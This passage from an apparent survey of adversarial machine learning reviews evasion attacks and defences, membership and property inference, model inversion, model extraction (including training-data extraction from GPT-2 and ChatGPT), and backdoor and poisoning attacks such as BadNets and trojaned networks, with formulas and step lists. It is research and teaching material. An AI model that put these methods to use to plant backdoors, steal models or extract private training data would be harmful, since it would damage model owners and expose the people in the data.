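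Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent to search for the change to an image, within a set limit, that most increased the network's loss. The attack starts at a random point within the limit and repeatedly takes a small fast-gradient step, moving any pixel that exceeds the limit back to it. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images, and it always ended at a similar loss. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better, so a network that resisted this attack would also resist the others.

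On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, their network classified 98.8% of normal images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, ε was 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. Ordinary training had reached 95.2% on normal CIFAR-10 images, so the protection lowered that accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

Biggio and Roli thought it was a mistake to emphasize tiny changes in security tests. An attacker who can change an image by a certain amount has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works, and will usually prefer one that makes the network confidently wrong. They recommended a security evaluation curve instead.

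### New meanings for old words

In the Berkeley taxonomy, a targeted attack concerns particular inputs. Papernot and colleagues used the word for attacks that aim at a particular wrong class, and deep-learning researchers followed them. Biggio and Roli kept the older meaning under the name attack specificity, and called the newer one error specificity. The two are independent, as attacks on road signs show:

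| | Any wrong class will do | One chosen wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| **One particular sign** | The stop sign at one junction passes for anything else | That stop sign passes for a speed limit |
| **Any sign** | Cars misread whatever signs they pass | Any sign passes for a speed limit |

The Berkeley group did not need the second distinction because a spam filter has only two classes, so a misclassified spam message can only end up as legitimate mail. In a network with 1,000 classes, some errors matter much more than others. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, pointed out that confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman may not matter, so they used randomly chosen wrong classes in their tests on a large image collection.

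"Adversarial example" also largely displaced "evasion" in deep-learning research, although evasion is something an attacker does and an adversarial example is the resulting input. Szegedy and colleagues used the term for a correctly classified image changed very slightly so that the network misclassifies it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) preferred a broader definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. A spam message written from scratch to pass a filter fits only the broader definition, because there is no original to compare it with.

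### Attackers who know the defence

By 2017, many researchers were trying to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against three attackers. The first does not know a detector is present, the second knows its type and training method, and the third knows everything about it.

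Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors with attacks adapted to them. One of the detectors adds an extra class to the network and trains the network to assign adversarial examples to that class. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the examples made by an attacker who was unaware of it. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector treated the extra class as one more class to avoid and succeeded every time, with the average L₂ change rising only from 2.05 to 2.26.

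Carlini and Wagner added to the confusion by using "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who knows the classifier completely but is unaware of the detector. Biggio and Roli use the same term for a black-box attacker. *Gradient Similarity* (2018), a paper on another detector, follows Carlini and Wagner's usage.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference whose designers had reported robustness against white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which denied the attacker a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Neural networks in the 2013 malware experiment had seemed secure for a similar reason.

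If a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can keep the rounding when calculating the network's answer but leave it out when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow. If a defence makes random changes to each image, the attacker can average the gradient over many such changes. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the seventh. The other two defences they examined used adversarial training. One of these, by Mądry and colleagues, still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, close to the original result.

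They also listed warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a black-box attack that works better than a white-box one. Other researchers began to treat a defence without these signs as sound, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that the list does not cover every case. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks that defeated combinations of weak defences about as easily as they defeated the individual defences.

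After these results, researchers expected anyone proposing a defence to test it with adaptive attacks, which are designed against that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. They found that no single strategy worked against all thirteen and concluded that such tests cannot be automated.

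The term "white-box" now meant that an attacker knew the defence as well as the classifier. Taxonomies were slower to add detail. *SoK* (2024), a review of what attackers know, criticises earlier overviews for barely going beyond the white-box and black-box labels. Its own account of attackers also includes their access to data, code and computing power.

### Would a real attacker keep changes small?

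Gilmer and colleagues argued that most research on defences had little to do with security. They found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image, may make only changes with a small norm, and wins if the classifier gets the changed image wrong. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make imperceptible changes, and found none.

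Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is the stop sign. Researchers often warned that subtle changes to a sign could cause a self-driving car to crash, but an attacker could cover the sign or knock it over instead, and a car must cope with missing signs anyway. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will accept cropping or a large border. Gilmer and colleagues exempted earlier work on spam and malware from their criticism because it had described plausible attackers.

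Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole image by one pixel is barely visible but usually produces a large norm. Gilmer and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 0% with an attack that altered only the background and left each digit legible. In another test, they drew a line at random across each image and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

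They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker leaves the input unchanged and hopes the model misclassifies it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the error rate on normal images from 4.8% to 12.7%, so it would make this attack more successful.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument in the paper. He wrote that security depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, and that the fast gradient sign method finds errors very reliably. The right choice of model therefore depends on how often attacks occur. In one comparison, a defended model was better than an undefended one if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. With the CIFAR-10 figures above, the threshold would be about 15% if the undefended network failed on every attacked image.

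He also defended research on small-norm perturbations as basic science that might help security later. He and his colleagues had intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, because a tiny change should leave an image's true class the same, so nobody has to relabel it. But the paper notes that the best solutions did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, separates two questions that people in the dispute often confuse: what hypothetical attacker a threat model defines, and whether such an attacker exists in a given application. A defence can therefore pass a fair test under its own threat model and still be of little use to a company. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism is strongest against papers that justified such tests by citing real attackers.

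### Did the field begin in 2004 or 2013?

Biggio and Roli call the altered spam of 2004 and 2005 the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. By 2013, researchers had held workshops on the subject, published a taxonomy, and studied attacks on training data. Biggio and Roli also co-authored the 2013 malware paper, which included gradient attacks on handwritten digits that altered a 3 to pass for a 7. In their view, deep-learning researchers later rediscovered much that was already known, including surrogates and iterative gradient attacks.

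Biggio and Roli describe two independent discoveries. They have a personal stake in this history, but others support important parts of their account. Carlini and Wagner credit both 2013 papers with demonstrating evasion attacks on neural networks. Gilmer and colleagues agree that research on small perturbations developed mostly without close connections to earlier security work. Szegedy and colleagues cite none of the work on spam or malware, which is consistent with an independent discovery.

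The case for 2013 is that the attacks described that year differed from earlier ones. Spammers had made visible changes to fool simple classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes people could hardly see made leading image networks fail, and that the same altered images could fool networks with different designs and training data. Tekeste and colleagues reject 2014, when the paper appeared at a conference, as the field's starting date, but accept that the field gained recognition across computing only from then on. The evidence favours dating the study of attacks on learning systems to 2004 or earlier, and the study of adversarial examples in deep networks to 2013.

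### Image robustness in 2025–2026

Image classifiers remain vulnerable even under the simplifying assumption that attackers make only small-norm changes to an image. Researchers can certify some networks by proving that no adversarial example exists within a given limit. But as Biggio pointed out in his 2025 lecture, this is feasible only in simple cases, and researchers still have to rely on simulated attacks for other networks.

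Choosing among these attacks is difficult because researchers report that each new one outperforms the rest. Biggio and colleagues therefore tested more than 100 implementations in about 1,000 configurations. In 2026, Tekeste and colleagues recommended using strong adaptive attacks and standard benchmarks such as RobustBench, and measuring accuracy on both normal and attacked images. They expect real robustness to take more than "patching gradients", and report that some researchers want models to learn causal relationships that stay the same across settings.

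## Inference about training data and theft of models

A model's answers may reveal whose data it was trained on, what those data had in common, or how the model works, so an attacker can do harm without causing any misclassifications. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers developed a separate class of attack to extract each of these kinds of information.

### Finding one person in pooled data

Geneticists encountered a related problem first. Studies that look for genes linked to a disease often published only summary statistics, such as how common each genetic variant was among the participants. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed that such statistics can reveal individual participants, contrary to what many researchers had assumed.

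Their test needs a person's own genetic data, the averages for the pool, and the averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. At each marker, a position in the genome with two common variants, it calculates

D = |Y − R| − |Y − M|

where Y is the share of the person's two gene copies that have a given variant (0, 0.5 or 1), R is the variant's frequency in the reference population, and M its frequency in the pool. D is positive if the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. The test then checks whether the average of D over all markers is significantly above zero.

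If a variant has a frequency of 0.30 and a person with two copies joins a pool of 100 people, the expected frequency in the pool rises only to 0.307. That increase of 0.007 is far smaller than the random variation of about 0.03 between groups of that size. But over tens of thousands of markers, the small shifts add up, while the random variation largely cancels out.

Homer and colleagues tested their method on mixtures of real DNA and identified every contributor to mixtures of more than 40 people, with no false positives, even when a person supplied well under 1% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, the method also flagged the contributors' parents and children, so an attacker may need only a relative's genetic data. The attacker may learn that the person took part in a study of patients with a particular disease, but learns nothing new about the person's genome.

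### Properties of a whole training set

Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013), in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, looked for facts about a training set as a whole. They imagined a company that wants to know why a competitor's speech recogniser works better than its own, and discovers that most of the training recordings came from women. This kind of attack is now called property inference. Their version requires the complete classifier, which an attacker may be able to extract from software on sale, and has four steps:

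1. Assemble many training sets, some with the property of interest and some without it.
2. Train a classifier of the target's type on each one.
3. Train a further classifier, the meta-classifier, to tell the two groups apart by their internal numbers.
4. Apply the meta-classifier to the internal numbers of the target.

In one experiment, the property was that all the speakers had an Indian English accent. This type of speech recogniser contains a small statistical model for each phoneme, or unit of sound, and the meta-classifier labelled 91% of these models correctly. Accuracy rose to 97% when the researchers used only the five phonemes that best distinguished the accent.

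Ateniese and colleagues deliberately used extreme training sets. They admitted that a product trained on such biased data would probably work badly, and they had no legal permission to attack a commercial one. Distinguishing a training set in which 60% of speakers had an accent from one in which 50% did would presumably be much harder.

They also pointed out that differential privacy does not prevent the attack, because an accent that all the speakers share does not depend on any single record.

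### Model inversion

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, introduced model inversion with a medical example. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is hard to dose because the right amount depends partly on two genes. The researchers studied a linear model that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight, race and other medication. An attacker who knows the patient's dose and some of the other facts can run the model for each possible version of a gene and see which fits best. Formally, the attacker picks the version that maximises

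Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × … × p_d(x_d)

The sum runs over all patient descriptions x that have this version of the gene and match the known facts. The actual dose is y, the model's prediction is f(x), and π measures how plausible the difference between them is. Each pᵢ is the frequency of the value xᵢ in the data.

For example, suppose 40% of patients have version A of a gene, 40% have version B and 20% have version C. For a patient of a certain age and weight, the model predicts a dose of 40 mg a week with version A, 30 mg with B and 20 mg with C, with a typical error of 5 mg. If the patient takes 21 mg a week, the probability that they have version C is about 71%, although it is the rarest version.

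In the real data, the attack identified which version of a gene a patient had with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% for guessing from frequencies alone. It was only about 5 percentage points less accurate than a model trained to predict the gene. Differential privacy stopped the attack at strict settings (ε of 1 or less). But in simulated clinical trials, the noise in the dosing model at an ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death or other serious harm by up to 26% compared with the usual fixed starting dose.

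This method tries every possible value of the unknown feature, which is impossible for a photograph. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used gradient descent instead. Their target was a face recogniser that returns a confidence between 0 and 1 for each person it knows. The attacker knows only a name and starts with a blank image x, then repeatedly adjusts the pixels to

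minimise 1 − f_name(x)

where f_name(x) is the confidence that x shows the named person. This is the hill-climbing once used against biometric match scores, with gradients in place of random changes.

The researchers trained three recognisers on photographs of 40 people. The attack on the simplest took 1.4 seconds per face. Online workers were asked to match each reconstruction to one of five photographs, or to say that the person was not there, and were right about 75% of the time. Reconstructions from the two larger networks were blurrier, and an attacker limited to queries would have needed 50 to 80 days for each. Rounding the confidence values to the nearest 0.05 made even the reconstructions from the simplest recogniser unrecognisable. But the researchers did not test an attack adapted to rounding, and Adler had got around rounded scores in 2004.

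### Does inversion reveal more than a population fact?

In the warfarin case, the link between genes and dose holds for everyone, so the attack works even on patients who were never in the training data. Removing a patient's record would not protect that patient. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) made this objection, following an earlier critique by the computer scientist Frank McSherry. If a privacy breach means learning anything about a person from a model's output, no useful model can avoid one.

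Shokri and colleagues had a similar objection to the face attack. The attack reconstructs an average of everything in a class, and that average was recognisable only because each class contained photographs of one person. When they ran the attack on a network that recognises objects such as ships and trucks, the resulting images were unrecognisable.

The objection is strong against the warfarin study, where accuracy was only 4% higher for people in the training data. It is weaker against another of the 2015 experiments, in which Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a decision tree built from 332 people's answers to a survey on steak and risk-taking. The survey also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. The published tree included the number of respondents on each path. Using these counts, the attack identified 21% of the respondents who had admitted to cheating, with no false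 positives. It was far less precise for people whose answers were not used to train the tree, so the tree did leak information about its own respondents.

The leak can also be very small. On a larger survey about marriage, the same attack again produced no false positives, but it identified only 0.7% of the people who had said they watched pornographic films. Its overall accuracy was slightly lower than always guessing "no" would achieve.

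Later attacks also overcame some of the limits on reconstructing images. In *The Secret Revealer*, Jia describes a method with high success rates against deep networks. It uses public images to learn what faces look like, then searches only among plausible faces.

### Membership inference

Shokri and colleagues asked whether a particular record was in the training data, a narrower question that avoids the problem of population facts. They regarded it as essentially the question Homer and colleagues had asked about pooled DNA, except that the attacker can only query a model. The answer can be sensitive, for instance if the model was trained on patients with one disease.

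The attack relies on the fact that models often behave differently on data they have already seen. A classifier may give the correct class a probability of 0.99 for a training record and 0.7 for a similar new one. To learn what the difference looks like, the attacker builds imitations of the target, called shadow models, whose training data are known:

1. Collect data that resemble the target's training data.
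2. Draw several training sets from them and train a shadow model on each, with the same algorithm or commercial service that produced the target.
3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with new ones, and label the resulting probabilities "in" or "out".
4. Train an attack model to distinguish "in" from "out".
5. Query the target with the record in question, and pass the probabilities to the attack model.

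An attacker without data similar to the target model's training data can create some by starting with a random record and keeping any change that makes the model more confident about a chosen class. This took an average of 156 queries per record.

The main experiments used a Google service that trained models for customers without revealing how. One model sorted shoppers into 100 types by which of 600 products they had bought. Of the records that the attack labelled as training data, 93.5% were training data (its precision), and it found over 99% of the training records (its recall). With artificial records, precision was about 90%, but recall fell to 53%.

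These figures come from tests with equal numbers of members and non-members. If only 1% of the people an attacker checks were in the training data, the main test's error rates would give a precision of about 13%. An attacker who suspects that a particular person is in the data can therefore learn much more than one who searches a whole city.

Overfitting, which means fitting the training data better than new data, explains much of the leak:

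| Google model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers, 2 types | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shoppers, 10 types | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shoppers, 50 types | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Shoppers, 100 types | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Income above $50,000 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Hospital procedures, 100 types | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

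Guessing would give 50%, so the attack did no better than chance on the income model. Overfitting is only one cause of leakage. A model trained by Amazon on the same shoppers overfitted more than Google's but leaked less. The number of classes also matters, because a model with more classes gives the attacker more probabilities to use.

Hiding those probabilities gave only partial protection. In tests on the researchers' own shopping model, returning just the most likely class lowered the attack's accuracy from 92% to 66%. Moderate regularization lowered it to 77% and also raised the model's accuracy on new shoppers from 66% to 72%. Stronger regularization lowered the attack's accuracy to 53% but made the model less accurate than it was without regularization.

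Other researchers soon simplified the attack. *ML-Leaks* (2018) describes a version with one shadow model instead of many, and another that works without knowledge of the target model's structure. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), the attacker mostly treats high confidence as a sign of membership, a method that earlier work had found nearly as accurate as shadow training.

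### Model extraction

An attacker may also want the model itself. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied services that let customers train a model and charge others for each query. An attacker who can rebuild the model from a few answers no longer has to pay for predictions.

The simplest case is logistic regression, which turns d input values into a probability:

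f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β)))

The attacker does not know the d weights in w or the constant β. But rearranging the formula gives

ln [f(x) / (1 − f(x))] = w·x + β

so each answer provides one linear equation. With d + 1 unknowns, d + 1 queries are enough, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

Three queries can recover a logistic regression model with two inputs, regardless of how many records it was trained on. For example, if the query (0, 0) returns 0.269, then β = ln(0.269/0.731) = −1. If (1, 0) returns 0.731, then w₁ + β = 1, so w₁ = 2. If (0, 1) returns 0.182, then w₂ + β = −1.5, so w₂ = −0.5. Nelson and colleagues had already given the same query count for linear spam filters that reveal their scores.

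The attacker can solve the equations for a neural network only approximately. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Decision trees need another method because they return the same answer for a range of inputs. The attacker uses the exact confidence value to identify which branch of the tree an input reached, then changes one feature at a time to find where the branch ends. If a tree returns a confidence of 0.83 for every income from 20,000 to 40,000 and other values outside that range, the attacker has found two of its rules.

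Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on two commercial services by extracting models they had trained in their own accounts. Each copy's predictions matched the original's on every input tested.

| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
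| BigML | Decision tree, steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The larger attack on Amazon cost 15 cents. These were small models even in 2016, and the attacker knew or could guess their type.

Withholding the confidence values slows extraction but does not stop it. Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers, which uses only the predicted class, needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations. Another approach trains a copy, queries the target where the copy is least certain, and retrains. The copy reached over 99% agreement with the target after an average of 827 queries.

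By 2025, researchers had studied model-copying attacks on many other systems. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) cites such attacks on image-translation models, reinforcement-learning systems and services built on the language model BERT.

### Why "privacy" covers both people and models

Surveys classified these attacks differently. In *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues added privacy to the traditional goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but grouped it with confidentiality. Biggio and Roli's 2018 matrix placed model extraction and model inversion together under privacy, which they took to cover private information about the system as well as its users. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) also counts stolen parameters as a privacy violation. By contrast, *Security and Privacy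 for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists confidentiality and privacy as separate but related goals.

Huang and colleagues added privacy as a category in 2011 with users in mind. Later frameworks kept the same three violations, and probably classified model theft under privacy because it fit neither of the other two.

Stealing a model can also help an attacker recover its training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face recogniser and then inverted the copy, which took about 41,000 queries for all 40 faces, compared with about 800,000 for inverting the original through queries. Some models store training examples among their parameters, so copying such a model also copies those examples.

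But a single label hides differences in who suffers the harm and what would prevent it:

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Who is harmed | Does differential privacy help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a known record was in the training data | The person the record describes | Yes, at some cost in accuracy |
| Property inference | A fact about the training data as a whole | The owner of the data | No |
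| Model inversion | A hidden attribute, or a typical member of a class | A person, who need not be in the training data | With warfarin, only at settings that endangered patients |
| Model extraction | The model's parameters or behaviour | The owner of the model | No |
| Training-data extraction | Passages or images that the model has memorised | The people who made them or appear in them | Partly; it protects repeated material less well |

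### Memorised text and copied language models

Training-data extraction, unlike membership inference, does not require the attacker to have the record already. In 2020 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 passages with the language model GPT-2. They ranked these with membership tests, for example by comparing the probabilities that GPT-2 and a smaller model gave each passage. Of the 1,800 passages they checked, 604 came word for word from the training data, and some contained names and telephone numbers.

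In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that commercial chatbots were also vulnerable by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually began producing other text, and about $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 memorised passages. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, although it had not memorised most of the books they tested. The finding moved the dispute from personal data towards copyright.

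Membership inference has worked less well on language models. In 2024 Duan and colleagues tested several attacks on models with public training data and found that most did little better than guessing. These models see most passages only about once, which leaves little overfitting to detect. Some earlier successful tests had compared old training text with newer text, so they may have detected the text's date rather than its membership. Hayes and colleagues obtained better results in 2025 by training many reference models, but the attacks remained weak in realistic conditions. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) also notes that effective attacks typically need many shadow models, which are expensive to train at this scale. Because the attacks are unreliable, a failed test is poor evidence that a document was not in the training data.

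Model extraction now takes two forms. One solves for a model's parameters. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues used algebra loosely similar to the equations of 2016 to recover the exact final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, though the rest of each network remained unknown. The other form, which worries companies more, is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a large number of another model's answers. This copies selected abilities, so the new model need not have the same parameters or even the same design as the original. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

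## Backdoors in neural networks

In a backdoor attack, the victim receives a model that works normally unless an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs.

A backdoor is a causative attack under the 2006 taxonomy, and Gu, Liu and colleagues called it that in a longer 2019 journal version of *BadNets*. But the label does not cover the later step, in which someone adds the trigger to an input.

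Activating a backdoor looks like evasion, but evasion exploits errors in an honestly trained network, so the attacker has to search for a change that works. A backdoor attacker picks the change in advance and trains the network to respond to it. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers eliminated adversarial examples, because recognising a particular feature is a normal task for a neural network.

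### BadNets and outsourced training

The victim in *BadNets* lacks the computing power to train a large network. This user sends the training data and the network's design to a trainer, who returns the finished weights. The user then tests the network on data the trainer has never seen and accepts it only if it reaches a target accuracy a*. A malicious trainer needs a network F for which

accuracy of F on the user's clean test data ≥ a*

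F(x) = l(x) for every input x that contains the trigger

where l(x) is the wrong class that the attacker wants. Adding a second network to look for the trigger would change the design, which the user might notice, so the backdoor has to fit into the weights. To achieve this, the trainer copies some of the training images, stamps the trigger onto the copies, changes their labels, and trains on the originals and the copies together.

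For digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in a corner that is normally dark. Gu and colleagues used the single pixel to make networks misread one digit as another, and tested all 90 combinations. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger. In another test, the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up. That network made slightly fewer errors on clean digits than the one without a backdoor (0.48% against 0.50%).

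The traffic-sign network sorted American signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Accuracy on clean signs, average | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
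| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The paper reports that accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1%, but the drop was larger with the bomb sticker. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by up to 12 percentage points across all three stickers, so a user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. The researchers also put a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

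Many users download a trained network and retrain part of it for a new task, which is called transfer learning. To test whether a backdoor survives this, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs, kept its early layers, and retrained the last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network retrained in the same way from one without a backdoor correctly classified 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of signs with the trigger.

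The backdoor therefore survived in a weaker form, causing extra errors. Gu and colleagues strengthened it by increasing the weights leading into the neurons that responded to the trigger. When they multiplied these weights by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and to 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract seems to come from this strengthened version.

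The idea had several origins. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) cites Geigel's 2013 article "Neural network trojan". In *Neural Trojans* (2017), Liu, Xie and Srivastava also described a vendor who hides malicious behaviour in a network before selling it.

### Attacks without control of training

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied a much weaker attacker, such as an employee who can slip a few labelled photographs into the training data of a company's face recogniser. This attacker knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the data. The trigger was a pair of glasses, meant to make the recogniser identify anyone wearing them as a chosen colleague.

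To hide the glasses from anyone inspecting the training data, the attacker blends them into each face:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

Here x is a pixel of the original photograph, k is the corresponding pixel of the glasses, and α sets how visible the glasses are. Chen and colleagues used α = 0.2 in the training photographs and α = 1 when using the backdoor, so that the glasses were fully visible, as if the person were wearing them. With one pair of sunglasses, 57 poisoned photographs were enough for a success rate above 90%. Five were enough for a narrower backdoor that responded only to slightly noisy versions of one photograph.

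The 57 poisoned photographs were a tiny fraction of the dataset's roughly 600,000 images, but they could have made up about a tenth of those labelled with the target's name, since the dataset covered 1,283 people with an average of about 470 images each. The training procedure also sampled the same number of images of each person. An attacker might need more photographs to impersonate someone who appears in the data much more often.

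Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, assumed the opposite kind of access. Their attacker downloads a finished network, alters it and republishes it, without ever seeing the original training data. The attack has three steps:

1. Choose a shape for the trigger and an internal neuron with strong connections, then adjust the pixels inside the shape until the neuron responds strongly.
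2. For each class, adjust an artificial image until the network assigns it to that class with high confidence. These images replace the missing training data.
3. Retrain the later layers on each artificial image twice, once with its normal class and once with the trigger and the attacker's class.

The second step is a form of model inversion. The resulting faces usually look nothing like the real people, but they help the network retain what it has learned. Across five applications, including face and speech recognition, the attack added an average of 2.35% to the errors on normal data, and the trigger worked about 97% of the time. The attack took minutes to hours, while training some networks from scratch takes weeks or months.

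Liu and colleagues had less success with simpler methods. When they continued training a face recogniser on trigger-stamped photographs of other people, the trigger worked on only 36% of images of the people the network was originally trained to recognise. The small weight changes could not override what the network had learned about those faces.

### Clean labels and federated learning

Chen and colleagues let the attacker choose the labels of the poisoned images, but in a clean-label backdoor the attacker can't do this. An attacker might, for example, add the trigger to harmless programs and submit them to a service that labels files with antivirus software. The labels are correct, so checking them doesn't expose the attack. According to NIST (2025), clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples. A likely reason is that harmless programs already have features that identify them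 as harmless, so the classifier can often label them correctly without learning the trigger.

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the changes to a central server, which averages them. If 100 participants contribute equally, each participant's changes count for one hundredth of the average. An attacker can train a backdoored copy and multiply its changes by 100 to offset the averaging. If the other participants' changes are small, the shared model then becomes almost identical to the attacker's copy.

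In federated learning, the server can limit the size of each participant's contribution, which weakens backdoor attacks but usually reduces accuracy. NIST reports that most of these backdoors disappear from the shared model unless the attacker keeps taking part. Backdoors last longer if the attacker puts them in weights that the model rarely uses.

| Variant | Access before deployment | Control over labels | Access after deployment |
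|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced training (*BadNets*) | All training data and the training process | Yes | Add the trigger to an input |
| Data poisoning (Chen and colleagues) | A few training examples | Yes, for those examples | Add the trigger to an input |
| Clean-label poisoning | Some training examples | No | Add the trigger to an input |
| Altered model (Liu and colleagues) | The finished model, but not its original data | Not needed for the original data | Add the trigger to an input |
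| Federated learning | One or more participants' updates | Yes, for their own data | Add the trigger to an input |

### From targeted poisoning to a separate class

Researchers first placed backdoors in existing categories of attack. Chen and colleagues called their backdoor attack targeted because it made the model predict a wrong class that the attacker had chosen. In 2018, Biggio and Roli grouped backdoors with other poisoning attacks on integrity in their matrix of attacks.

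Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, made backdoor poisoning a separate category from indiscriminate and targeted poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning causes as many errors as possible, targeted poisoning causes errors on particular inputs that the attacker leaves unchanged, and backdoor poisoning causes errors on inputs that contain a trigger. An attacker who wants a network to misread one particular stop sign can use targeted poisoning without altering the sign. With a backdoor, the attacker has to put a trigger, such as a sticker, on the sign, but can use the same trigger to make the network misread any other stop sign.

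NIST adopted a similar division and describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. This description fits the work of Chen and colleagues well, but Liu and colleagues planted backdoors by altering networks, without touching the original training data. NIST's scheme allows for this by also listing control of the model or its source code as a means of attack. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) divides attacks mainly by whether they poison training data.

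Backdoors also became a supply-chain problem, in which the danger comes from a supplier's model, data or software. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) listed 11 attacks, including "attacking the ML supply chain", as the Shostack + Friends Blog noted. NIST now has a category for supply-chain attacks as well as one for backdoor poisoning.

The supply-chain category covers cases that checking the training data would miss. Schneier (2022), in *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*, discusses a backdoor added by the compiler, the software that translates a model into a form a computer can run. The security researcher Ross Anderson concluded that users need to know where everything involved came from, and even the order in which the model received its training data.

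### Was the red herring attack a forerunner?

The red herring attack of 2006 resembles a backdoor. The worm's author controlled both the training samples and the later inputs, so NIST's claim that "only" backdoor attacks involve control of both is doubtful if taken literally. A defender who tested Polygraph's signature on the worms collected so far would have found nothing wrong, just as the user in *BadNets* sees normal accuracy.

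The red herring attack on Polygraph works in the opposite way to a backdoor. The worm's author escaped detection by leaving out a useless string that the signature required. Polygraph had learned too narrow a description of the worm, whereas a backdoored network learns an extra rule that applies only when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues cite the Polygraph attacks as earlier work on corrupting training, but not as the source of their idea. The red herring attack is a forerunner of backdoors in that it manipulates both training and later inputs, but there is little sign that it influenced *BadNets*.

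### Looking for a hidden trigger

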